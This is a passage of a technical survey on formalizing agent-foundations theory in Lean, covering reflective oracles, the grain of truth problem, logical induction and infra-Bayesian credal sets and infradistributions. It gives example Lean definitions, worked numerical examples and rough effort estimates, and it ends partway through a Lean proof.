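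Some Lean project may already have parts of this, so the work should start with a thorough search. The debate protocol's formalization counts oracle queries but leaves out Turing machines, so its developers could use such a library.

### Cheaper versions

The theory is simpler if every program halts with probability 1 whatever the oracle does. The probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 then add up to 1, and since neither can jump up in the limit, neither can jump down. This makes the output probabilities continuous, and the values in the original proof are unnecessary. But the formalizer has to prove that each program halts, and the restriction rules out agents that treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the world.

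Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of queries. The programs may query only within that set, and at most B times each. The proof turns n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. Each query has one main player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the probability that the oracle answers yes. Because a program may repeat a query and get independent answers, each main player also needs B copies, and B opponents that force the copies to use the same probabilities as the main player.

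With this version, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will also find the oracle. For a proof in Lean, though, applying Kakutani's theorem to the n answers is more direct and gives the same result without the extra players.

### An oracle computable in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each answer, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

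The program builds finer and finer tables of answers. A level-k table covers the first k queries, and its entries are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The program tests a table for consistency by running the programs in those queries for k steps. It then looks for a consistent table at the next level that changes no existing entry by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and backtracks if there is none. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the choice at each level eventually stops changing. The proof is described as constructive, but it uses the earlier existence theorem to show that the search can always continue, so a formal version still needs a fixed-point theorem.

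The paper also contains a mistake that Lean would catch. A program run with a table gets each answer with slightly less than the listed probability, and otherwise stops. The proof needs the probability of each output never to fall as the tables get finer. At level k, the definition subtracts 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from each answer's probability, while the proof subtracts 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose an entry is ½ at level 3 and 7/16 at level 4, which the rules allow. Under the definition, the probability of a yes falls from 7/16 to 13/32, so the lemma is false. Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ instead gives 3/8 at both levels.

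*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger margin, which repairs the lemma. But its formula still assigns a negative probability to a yes answer when the entry is 0, so the formal definition would have to replace negative values with 0.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that each player's beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because each player chooses the best response to their beliefs, so the set of strategies they consider possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

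A small example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the set of strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the other player uses is also in the set. This stops being true if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that programs with a given reflective oracle can compute. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. It also includes the best responses, because a program can compare two actions with a single query, and a tie leads to a random choice instead of an endless calculation. The oracle also fills in the missing probability for programs that may never halt, so a player can combine all the strategies in the set into a single prediction that another program with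 the oracle can compute.

Players who also have to learn the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium. In one example, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each thinks it very likely that any other behavior leads to zero reward forever, so neither experiments, and the second loses two-thirds of the rounds indefinitely. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while.

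In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, state that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. They supply a solution and extend reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, so anyone formalizing the grain of truth results should start from the 2025 paper. It cites other papers for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and the main result on Thompson sampling, so a complete mechanization would also have to include those proofs.

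### Rough costs

These guesses assume the project can copy an existing proof of Brouwer's theorem. Each row includes only the work not already counted in the rows above it.

| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence, for any `step` function | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Limit-computable oracle | 60 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 165 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
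| Grain of truth in known repeated games | 120 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 320 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The existence theorem scores 4 points per 100 hours, about the same as the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets and less than the translation theorem for natural latents. The limit-computable oracle scores 1.8, and most of its reuse value comes from the library of oracle programs. The last row is the least certain and could be wrong by a factor of three.

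All of these results score 1 for relevance. For example, Wyeth and colleagues ask which probability distributions programs can compute no matter which reflective oracle they use. That question builds on these results, but researchers can work on it with only paper proofs of them.

### Predicting other agents

Reflective oracles let an agent treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment, so it can reason about a world program that contains them as it would about any other program. Classical game theory starts with a list of players, but an agent in the real world has to work out which parts of its surroundings are making decisions.

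The most serious objection is that all the agents need the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road. Under one reflective oracle both keep left, and under another both keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, they crash, although each oracle's predictions are consistent. The theory therefore assumes much of the coordination one might want it to explain. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

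The results also depend on players valuing two actions exactly equally. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if you add small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like Matching Pennies, such ties almost never occur. The players then have no reason to randomize and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the actions tie exactly. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but I doubt anything similar happens between real AI systems.

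Even with better prediction, two of these agents both defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other's choice as fixed when it compares its own actions. Two FairBots cooperate in the same game.

The shared oracle is easier to justify when a single agent predicts its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues apply the theory to an agent that makes such predictions instead of planning far ahead, and that can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. They expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment contains no oracle.

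## Logical induction

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs correctly, but no program can compute one exactly. A logical inductor is an ordinary program whose beliefs about other programs, and about mathematics in general, start out poor and improve as it runs. *Logical Induction* (2016) defines logical inductors, constructs one and proves dozens of theorems about them, in more than 100 pages. Formalizing all of it would be a large project, but the paper divides into layers, and the easiest one to formalize contains most of the central argument.

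### The criterion

The stock-market definition needs four notions:

- A **deductive process** publishes a growing, finite list of sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- A **market** gives each sentence φ a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.
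- A **trader** chooses a strategy for each day. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means selling.
- A **plausible world** on day n makes each sentence true or false, makes every published sentence true, and respects "and", "or" and "not". It can still contain deeper contradictions. For example, it may give a remote digit of π two different values until the process publishes something that rules this out.

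A trader's worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

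Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market, with a profit of 50 cents for each day it has traded.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", every plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. This example would make a good test lemma, because a formalizer who values only shares in published sentences would count this portfolio as worthless.

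*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account of the logical induction criterion and its main consequences, and is an easier place to start.

### A market with one sentence

Traders react to today's prices, but those prices must be set to account for how the traders will react. A market with a single logical sentence shows how to resolve this circular dependence.

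Let T(p) be the number of shares a trader buys at price p. If the sentence has truth value w, which is 1 or 0, the trade gains T(p) · (w − p). We need a price at which this gain is not positive for either value of w. Consider the map

> p ↦ clip(p + T(p)),

where clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The map is continuous and sends [0, 1] to itself, so by the intermediate value theorem it has a fixed point. There are three cases:

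- If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then T(p) = 0 and there is no trade.
- If p = 1, then T(p) ≥ 0. The trader may buy, but only at the full price of $1.
- If p = 0, then T(p) ≤ 0. The trader may sell, but receives nothing.

For example, T(p) = 3 · (0.6 − p) gives a price of 60 cents, and T(p) = 2 − p gives a price of $1. The argument fails for a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or above, because the map then has no fixed point. At every price, this trader gains at least 50 cents in one of the two worlds, which is why the definition requires continuous strategies.

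The case analysis is short in Lean:

```lean
theorem no_gain (p t w : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ w) (h1 : w ≤ 1)
    (fixed : max 0 (min 1 (p + t)) = p) : t * (w - p) ≤ 0 := by
  rcases lt_trichotomy t 0 with ht | ht | ht
  · rcases le_max_iff.mp fixed.ge with hp | hp
    · nlinarith
    · linarith [hp.trans (min_le_right _ _)]
  · simp [ht]
  · rcases min_le_iff.mp ((le_max_right _ _).trans fixed.le) with hp | hp
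    · nlinarith
    · linarith
```

Here `t` stands for T(p).

### The market maker, the budget rule and the trading firm

With k sentences, the number of shares a trader buys of one sentence may depend on all k prices. The same map, applied to each price, sends the cube [0, 1]ᵏ to itself. Brouwer's theorem, which has complete Lean proofs outside Mathlib, gives a fixed point. At that point, `no_gain` applies to each sentence separately, and summing the results shows that the whole trade gains nothing in any world. The market maker is the procedure that finds the fixed-point prices.

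The market maker can defeat only one trader, so the construction pools all the efficiently computable traders into one. One trader's large losses could hide another's gains, so a budget rule first limits what each can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and is $4 down in some plausible world, so it has $6 left there. If today's trade could lose $9 in that world, the rule scales the whole trade down to two-thirds. It uses the smallest such factor over all plausible worlds, and stops the trader for good if its original strategy would already have used up the budget. A trader that never comes close to its limit trades as before.

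The pooled trader is the trading firm. It includes trader number k with every whole-dollar budget b, at weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The largest possible losses, multiplied by their weights, add up to $2. If trader k with budget b is worth x dollars in some world, the firm is therefore worth at least

> 2^(−k−b) · x − 2.

If any trader exploited the market, the trading firm would too. Each day the firm submits its strategy, and the market maker sets prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, so no trader can.

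"Almost" is there because a program can't generally calculate the fixed point exactly. The algorithm searches through rational prices until the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. Combined with the bound above, this means trader k with budget b is never worth more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. A Lean version should include this inequality as a separate theorem, because it holds on every day, whereas the criterion only rules out unlimited profit.

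### Existence without logic or computers

The existence proof uses very little about sentences, proofs or programs. A first formalization can replace the deductive process with a shrinking set of plausible worlds, and the efficiently computable traders with any countable list:

```lean
structure Trade (S : Type) (n : ℕ) where
  support : Finset S
  shares : (ℕ → S → ℝ) → S → ℝ
  cont : ∀ φ, Continuous fun P => shares P φ
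  past : ∀ P Q, (∀ i ≤ n, P i = Q i) → shares P = shares Q

noncomputable def worth {S : Type} (T : ∀ n, Trade S n)
    (P : ℕ → S → ℝ) (w : S → Bool) (n : ℕ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), ∑ φ ∈ (T i).support,
    (T i).shares P φ * ((if w φ then (1 : ℝ) else 0) - P i φ)

def Exploits {S : Type} (W : ℕ → Set (S → Bool)) (T : ∀ n, Trade S n)
    (P : ℕ → S → ℝ) : Prop :=
  let values := {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ w ∈ W n, x = worth T P w n}
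  BddBelow values ∧ ¬ BddAbove values

theorem exists_inductor {S : Type} (W : ℕ → Set (S → Bool))
    (hW : Antitone W) (traders : ℕ → ∀ n, Trade S n) :
    ∃ P : ℕ → S → ℝ, (∀ n φ, 0 ≤ P n φ ∧ P n φ ≤ 1) ∧
      ∀ k, ¬ Exploits W (traders k) P := sorry
```

`S` is the type of sentences and `W n` is the set of worlds still plausible on day n. `Antitone W` means that a world never becomes plausible again after the process has ruled it out. The field `past` stops a strategy from using future prices.

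This version needs Brouwer's theorem, the budget rule and the firm, but not rational approximations, since the market maker can use the exact fixed point. It also covers the polynomial-time traders, because there are only countably many programs. Once someone has defined polynomial time in Lean, proving that there is a market no polynomial-time trader can exploit takes only a few lines and no other results from complexity theory.

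The main thing missing from this version is the original theorem's guarantee that `P` is computable, which means that a computer could run the reasoner, at least in principle. This version guarantees only that a table of prices exists.

### Which version to state

`exists_inductor` has a subtler weakness. The prices may depend on the whole sequence `W`, including what the process will publish in the future. The original criterion also judges a market against one deductive process at a time, so somebody could tailor a market to that process using foreknowledge. The interesting property is universal: a single method that works for every deductive process and uses only what the process has published so far. In Lean:

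```lean
theorem universal {S : Type} (traders : ℕ → ∀ n, Trade S n) :
    ∃ A : (ℕ → Set (S → Bool)) → ℕ → S → ℝ,
      (∀ V W n, (∀ i ≤ n, V i = W i) → A V n = A W n) ∧
      ∀ W, Antitone W → (∀ n φ, 0 ≤ A W n φ ∧ A W n φ ≤ 1) ∧
        ∀ k, ¬ Exploits W (traders k) (A W) := sorry
```

The second line of the conclusion requires the prices for day n to depend only on what has happened by day n. The paper's construction already satisfies this, because the firm and the market maker use no information from later days. The universal theorem therefore takes hardly any more work than the plain one, so a formalizer should prove it instead.

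A separate question is whether the criterion is too strict. Each price in a logical inductor converges to a limit, which is 0 for every sentence that PA disproves. The criterion excludes a market that uses these limits from the first day, because a trader can exploit it. Let ψₙ be a false statement about a slow program, chosen so that the process won't disprove it until long after day n. Its limiting price is 0, so on day n the trader can buy n shares of ψₙ for nothing. The trader can't lose money, and some plausible world on day n still makes ψₙ true, so the trader's plausible worth has no upper bound.

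A natural way to weaken the criterion is to value shares only in worlds that the process never rules out, where this trader earns nothing. Researchers have studied a weak criterion that allows constant prices. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on an unpublished proof that any method meeting the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every process. The result may need extra technical assumptions. If it holds, a formalizer can state the original criterion without worrying about which version to choose. The result would also be a good candidate for Lean because it has no published proof.

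The forum index *logical induction* lists other follow-up work, including Vanessa Kosoy's 2017 measure-theoretic generalization. It also lists a 2016 post in which Garrabrant argues that the set of logical inductors is not convex, so mixing the prices of two logical inductors doesn't always produce another. *Logical Induction* suggests a variant in which traders submit a set of acceptable trades instead of a single one. A set-valued version of the market maker would probably need Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's.

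### A computable algorithm

To turn the existence proof into an algorithm, a formalizer has to restrict the strategies to ones that a program can read. The paper uses formulas built from prices and rational numbers with addition, multiplication, maximum and the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x). These formulas are all continuous and form a simple inductive type in Lean. The algorithm then searches for prices by testing one list of rational numbers after another. Each test is finite because only the truth values of the sentences being traded matter. Brouwer's theorem is still needed to prove that the search ends.

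"Computable" can mean two things in Lean. The first is that Lean can compile the definition, so anyone can run it. This is convincing evidence that the function is computable, but it is not a theorem about the function. The second is that the function satisfies Mathlib's formal predicate `Computable`. Proving this means justifying every operation the algorithm uses, which would be long and tedious for this algorithm. For most purposes, a compiled definition and a proof that no trader on the algorithm's list can exploit it would be enough.

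### Polynomial time in Lean

The full theorem relies on the concept of polynomial time, and Lean had little complexity theory to build on in 2025. Mathlib had a definition of polynomial-time computation by Turing machines, but little else beyond a proof that the identity function satisfies it. CSLib, a newer Lean library for computer science, may have improved on this, so a formalizer should check it before starting. Rocq had a better base. Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze used Rocq in 2021 to mechanize the Cook–Levin theorem, a central result about NP-complete problems.

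The time limit on traders is easy to formalize incorrectly. On day n, a logical-induction trader gets time polynomial in n. Complexity theorists normally measure running time against the length of the input, which on day 1,000 is only four digits. Under that definition, the trader would have far too little time to write down a long strategy. The formalizer can avoid this by giving the program n as a string of n ones.

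The existence theorem uses polynomial time only to list the traders. The theorems about what logical inductors believe require more, because their proofs construct specific traders and have to show that each one runs in polynomial time. This takes a sentence or two on paper, but in Lean someone would have to write each trader as a program for a particular machine and count its steps.

Using primitive recursive traders instead would take less work. A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. Mathlib already has a theory of these functions, with proofs that the usual operations on numbers and lists preserve the property. Every polynomial-time function is primitive recursive, so if no primitive recursive trader can exploit a market, no polynomial-time trader can either. A program can list all the primitive recursive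 functions, so the market is still computable. The resulting algorithm would be even slower than the original, but neither is intended for practical use.

### One trader for each property

*Logical Induction* sorts the properties of logical inductors into twelve groups. The proofs show that if a market lacked the property in question, some trader could exploit it. Each theorem therefore needs a new trader and proofs that its strategy is continuous, its losses are bounded and its gains are unbounded.

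To show that prices converge, suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. The proof uses a trader that buys gradually as the price falls and never holds more than one share. If it already holds H shares, it buys up to 1 − H more when the price is low and sells up to H when the price is high. Its profits then grow without limit while it risks less than $1. The trader buys gradually because the definition doesn't allow abrupt jumps between buying and selling. The one-share limit bounds its losses, since otherwise it might buy 10 shares before the price recovers, then 100, then 1,000.

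The same method shows that if PA can't disprove φ, the limiting price of φ is above 0. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 there, so the value of the trader's shares in such worlds would grow without limit.

The most important property is probably provability induction. If a program can quickly write down an endless sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the theorems' proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove that it always does. Once a logical inductor has learned the pattern, it assigns high probability by day n to the claim that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take a million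 years.

Convergence and limit coherence should come first in Lean. Limit coherence is the property that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over worlds consistent with the theory. Together with the existence theorem, these results would guard against a definition that is too strict or too loose. They also hold in the abstract version if the list contains the traders their proofs use. The paper includes self-contained proofs of both. Its appendix has shorter proofs that depend on more shared machinery, which would be worth building only for a project that covers many of the properties.

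### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The most relevant theorems for alignment concern a logical inductor's beliefs about itself. They need a theory such as PA that can express statements like "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents", so the formalizer has to translate the market's algorithm into arithmetic. This requires the market to be computable, so the existence theorem alone isn't enough.

Foundation already codes formulas and proofs as numbers, and Duclaux and colleagues work in an extension of PA, so their system can express every computable function. They write numbers in binary to keep proofs short. A logical-induction project wouldn't need binary, because a trader has enough time on day n to write n as a string of n symbols.

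One of these theorems deals with paradoxes. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price that day is 70 cents, χₙ is true and traders should buy. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false and they should sell. The theorem states that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows.

The abstract version gives a similar result without any arithmetic. Each day n has a new sentence χₙ, and the next morning a process that watches the market announces whether the price of χₙ on day n was below 80 cents. The universal theorem supplies a market for this process, because each day's prices depend only on past announcements. A trader that buys χₙ when it is clearly too cheap and sells when it is clearly too expensive gets its money the next day, so it never risks much. If the price of χₙ on day n didn't tend to 80 cents, this trader would exploit the market. A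 project could prove this in a few days and leave the self-referential sentence for later.

Under the self-trust theorem, roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least about p. This is a probabilistic version of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for tiling agents. The exact statement uses a continuous approximation to "above p", and a formalizer who replaced it with a sharp condition would be trying to prove something false. For example, let φ be the sentence "the inductor will later give φ a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so an inductor that learned this should now give φ a probability near 0.

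A logical inductor's trust in PA is similarly limited. For any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA assigns a probability on day n to the claim that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction, and this probability tends to 1 as n grows. But its probability for "PA is consistent" doesn't tend to 1, because PA can't prove that sentence.

### Rough costs

Each row includes only work not already counted in the rows above. The figures are guesses, and those in the last three rows could be wrong by a factor of three.

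| Layer | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence, universal version | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 70 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Convergence and limit coherence | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Computable algorithm | 15 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 105 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Polynomial time | 60 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 150 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Other property theorems | 10 | 30 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
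| Introspection and self-trust | 40 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 220 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Machine-checking the whole paper would take about 890 hours, or about 450 if proofs took a tenth of the time. The existence theorem scores 2.9 points per 100 hours, or 5.9 with faster proofs. The polynomial-time library would be useful far outside alignment, so it might make more sense to use primitive recursive traders until somebody else builds it.

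### What the theory is used for

Logical induction addresses logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about unproved statements. Levine suggests using it in games between programs, where an agent with a logical inductor could act on the probability that its opponent will cooperate, instead of having to find a proof as FairBot does.

Logical induction leaves open a major question in decision theory. An agent choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, including those it will never take. If the agent is a deterministic program, "the agent takes action 2" may be a provably false sentence. A logical inductor's probability for that sentence tends to 0, and probabilities conditional on it may then be meaningless. *Logical Induction* expresses the hope that they are reasonable before the proof is found, but doesn't guarantee it. Work on this question and on tiling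 with probabilities needs the theory, but researchers can use the paper proofs, so these layers score only 1 for relevance.

Recent papers have used the market idea more than the theorems. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses logical induction alongside the boundedly rational inductive agent, which gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. According to the paper, both theories make the efficient market hypothesis precise. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also cites logical induction.

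*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses traders to measure whether a language model's beliefs are consistent. It takes a finite set of related claims and the model's probability for each, then asks how large a profit a trader could guarantee with a portfolio of at most one share in total. Suppose a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation. A trader that sells half a share of each receives 60 cents and pays out exactly 50, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The paper also considers traders with limited abilities, and requires the model to give the same probability when a question is reworded or translated. The basic measure applies to existing systems and, because it involves only finite sets and sums, would be much easier to formalize than logical induction.

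### Slow, and correct only in the end

Critics object that the algorithm is far too slow to run and that its guarantees apply only in the limit. The paper acknowledges both points and states that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. It compares them with Solomonoff induction, an ideal of prediction that weights many predictors by their simplicity and success. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but its basic idea resembles methods that work well in practice.

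The criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If you replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because each trader could gain only a finite amount from the mistakes. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to determine which sentences are provable, since the price of an unprovable sentence would eventually be outside one of the margins after the day calculated for it.

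The bound from the construction holds at finite times, but it is very weak. The proof allows the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, to win up to 3 · 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 8 × 10³⁰. A trader that exploits a useful pattern might be much further down the list, where the bound is even weaker.

*Logical Induction* suggests the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as a source of open problems, and a formal version could help most there. A researcher could change the weights, the budgets or the class of traders in the Lean files, and the proof would have to produce a new explicit bound. If someone found a class of traders small enough to handle in practice but large enough to catch useful patterns, the same existence theorem would apply to it.

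## Infra-Bayesianism

Whereas logical induction is for reasoners that lack the time to work out what their beliefs imply, infra-Bayesianism is for learners in a world too complicated for them to describe, where every complete hypothesis they can form is false. The published proofs use a lot of analysis, but much of it isn't needed for the theorems most worth formalizing first.

### When every hypothesis is false

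Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time, and initially considers them equally likely. The true rate is 60%. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the learner favors 70% by odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1, and would pay almost 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, which is worth only 60 cents. More tosses would make the learner more confident in 70% without making its estimate more accurate.

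Here the remedy is to add 60% to the list. An agent in the physical world cannot do the same. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the world performs far more computation than the agent can, so any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be intractably large.

An agent surrounded by other learners faces the grain of truth problem even in a small world. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still consider the problem open, despite progress with reflective oracles, because nobody has found a general and natural set of strategies that includes the algorithms that learn to respond to those strategies.

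An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes part of the environment and leaves the rest unspecified. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but not what people will do. Its hypothesis can assign probabilities to the objects' movements and allow a range of human behaviors without assigning a probability to each one.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the set.

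Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays $1 on heads has a lower expectation of $0.40, and a bet that pays $1 on tails has a lower expectation of $0.30. These add up to $0.70, although the two bets together always pay $1, because the first bet is worst when the chance of heads is 0.4 and the second is worst when it is 0.7.

For finitely many outcomes, the Lean definitions are short:

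```lean
structure CredalSet (X : Type) [Fintype X] where
  dists : Set (X → ℝ)
  sub : dists ⊆ stdSimplex ℝ X
  nonempty : dists.Nonempty
  closed : IsClosed dists
  convex : Convex ℝ dists

noncomputable def CredalSet.lower {X : Type} [Fintype X]
    (C : CredalSet X) (f : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf ((fun p => ∑ x, p x * f x) '' C.dists)
```

Mathlib's `stdSimplex ℝ X` is the set of probability distributions on `X`. The coin's three values, 0.4, 0.3 and 1, make good test lemmas. The field `nonempty` matters because Lean defines the infimum of the empty set of real numbers as 0, so the value of a guaranteed $1 under an empty credal set would be $0.

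The coin tests would not reveal a missing `convex` in the definition, because the set containing only the two distributions with chances 0.4 and 0.7 gives every bet the same lower expectation as the whole interval between them. If the definition requires credal sets to be closed and convex, two sets that give every bet the same lower expectation are equal. This is a case of convex duality, and it follows from Mathlib's theorem that a hyperplane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it.

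### Regret against the worst case

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a game, now called a robust bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options called arms. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. In each round the learner picks an arm x, the environment picks any distribution in h*(x), where h* is the true hypothesis, and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution. The reward r(x, y) is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

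The benchmark V* is the best reward per round that a player who knew h* could guarantee:

> V* = max over x of the lower expectation of r(x, y) in h*(x).

The regret after T rounds is T · V* minus the learner's expected total reward. For the coin, the best guarantee comes from betting on heads, so V* is 0.4 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is $400. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the learner always bets on heads, it wins about $700 and its regret is −$300.

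More than one hypothesis can be true at once. A fair coin fits both "between 0.4 and 0.7" and "between 0.45 and 0.55", which guarantee 0.4 and 0.45 per round, respectively. A learner with low regret for every true hypothesis therefore has to win about 0.45 per round in the long run. As Appel and Kosoy note, this lets it benefit from an environment that isn't hostile.

It is easy to get the order of moves wrong in a formal definition. In a robust bandit, the environment can respond to the learner's choice of arm, so betting on heads or tails at random guarantees no more than 0.4. If the environment had to fix the coin's chance of heads first, a learner that bet on each side half the time would win half the rounds. A test lemma for the 0.4 bound could therefore be used to distinguish the two games.

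### What infradistributions add

Credal sets cause problems when the agent receives new information. In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet A pays $1 if a drawn ball is red or yellow, and bet B pays $1 if it is black or yellow. Bet A guarantees an expected value of only ⅓, because there may be no yellow balls, while B guarantees ⅔, so the agent plans to take B.

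The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditions each distribution in its credal set on this, the chance of red lies between ⅓ and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and ⅔. Bet A now guarantees ⅓ and B guarantees nothing, so the agent abandons its plan, even though both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

Infradistributions avoid this reversal. In the finite form that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, an infradistribution is a set of pairs called a-measures. Each pair contains a measure m, whose total need not be 1, and a constant b ≥ 0. It gives a bet f the value

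> Σ m(x) · f(x) + b,

and the lower expectation is the smallest value over all pairs. When the agent learns that some outcomes did not happen, it removes their mass from m and adds to b whatever they would have contributed to the bet's value.

If k of the 90 balls are black, the announcement leaves a mass of 30/90 on red and k/90 on black, with b = (60 − k)/90. Bet A is then worth (90 − k)/90, which is ⅓ in the worst case. Bet B is worth ⅔ for every k, so the agent still chooses B, as planned.

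A final step rescales the values so that a payoff of $0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of $1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the ranking of bets. In this example, the values already meet both conditions.

A credal set cannot always represent the updated beliefs. With a credal set, doubling a bet's payoffs always doubles its lower expectation, but this can fail after the update. Suppose yellow would have paid 50 cents. After the announcement and before rescaling, a bet that pays 50 cents on black is worth ⅓, since each of the 60 black or yellow balls pays 50 cents. A bet that pays $1 on black is also worth ⅓, because in the worst case all 60 balls are yellow.

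The main theorem about the update is that the agent's values after the news match its values before. It is short for finitely many outcomes:

```lean
structure AMeasure (X : Type) where
  mass : X → ℝ
  offset : ℝ

noncomputable def AMeasure.eval {X : Type} [Fintype X]
    (a : AMeasure X) (f : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  (∑ x, a.mass x * f x) + a.offset

noncomputable def AMeasure.update {X : Type} [Fintype X]
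    (L : X → Bool) (g : X → ℝ) (a : AMeasure X) : AMeasure X where
  mass x := if L x then a.mass x else 0
  offset := a.offset + ∑ x, (if L x then 0 else a.mass x * g x)

theorem AMeasure.eval_update {X : Type} [Fintype X] (L : X → Bool)
    (f g : X → ℝ) (a : AMeasure X) :
    (a.update L g).eval f = a.eval (fun x => if L x then f x else g x) := by
  have h : ∀ x, a.mass x * (if L x then f x else g x) =
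      (if L x then a.mass x else 0) * f x +
        (if L x then 0 else a.mass x * g x) := by
    intro x
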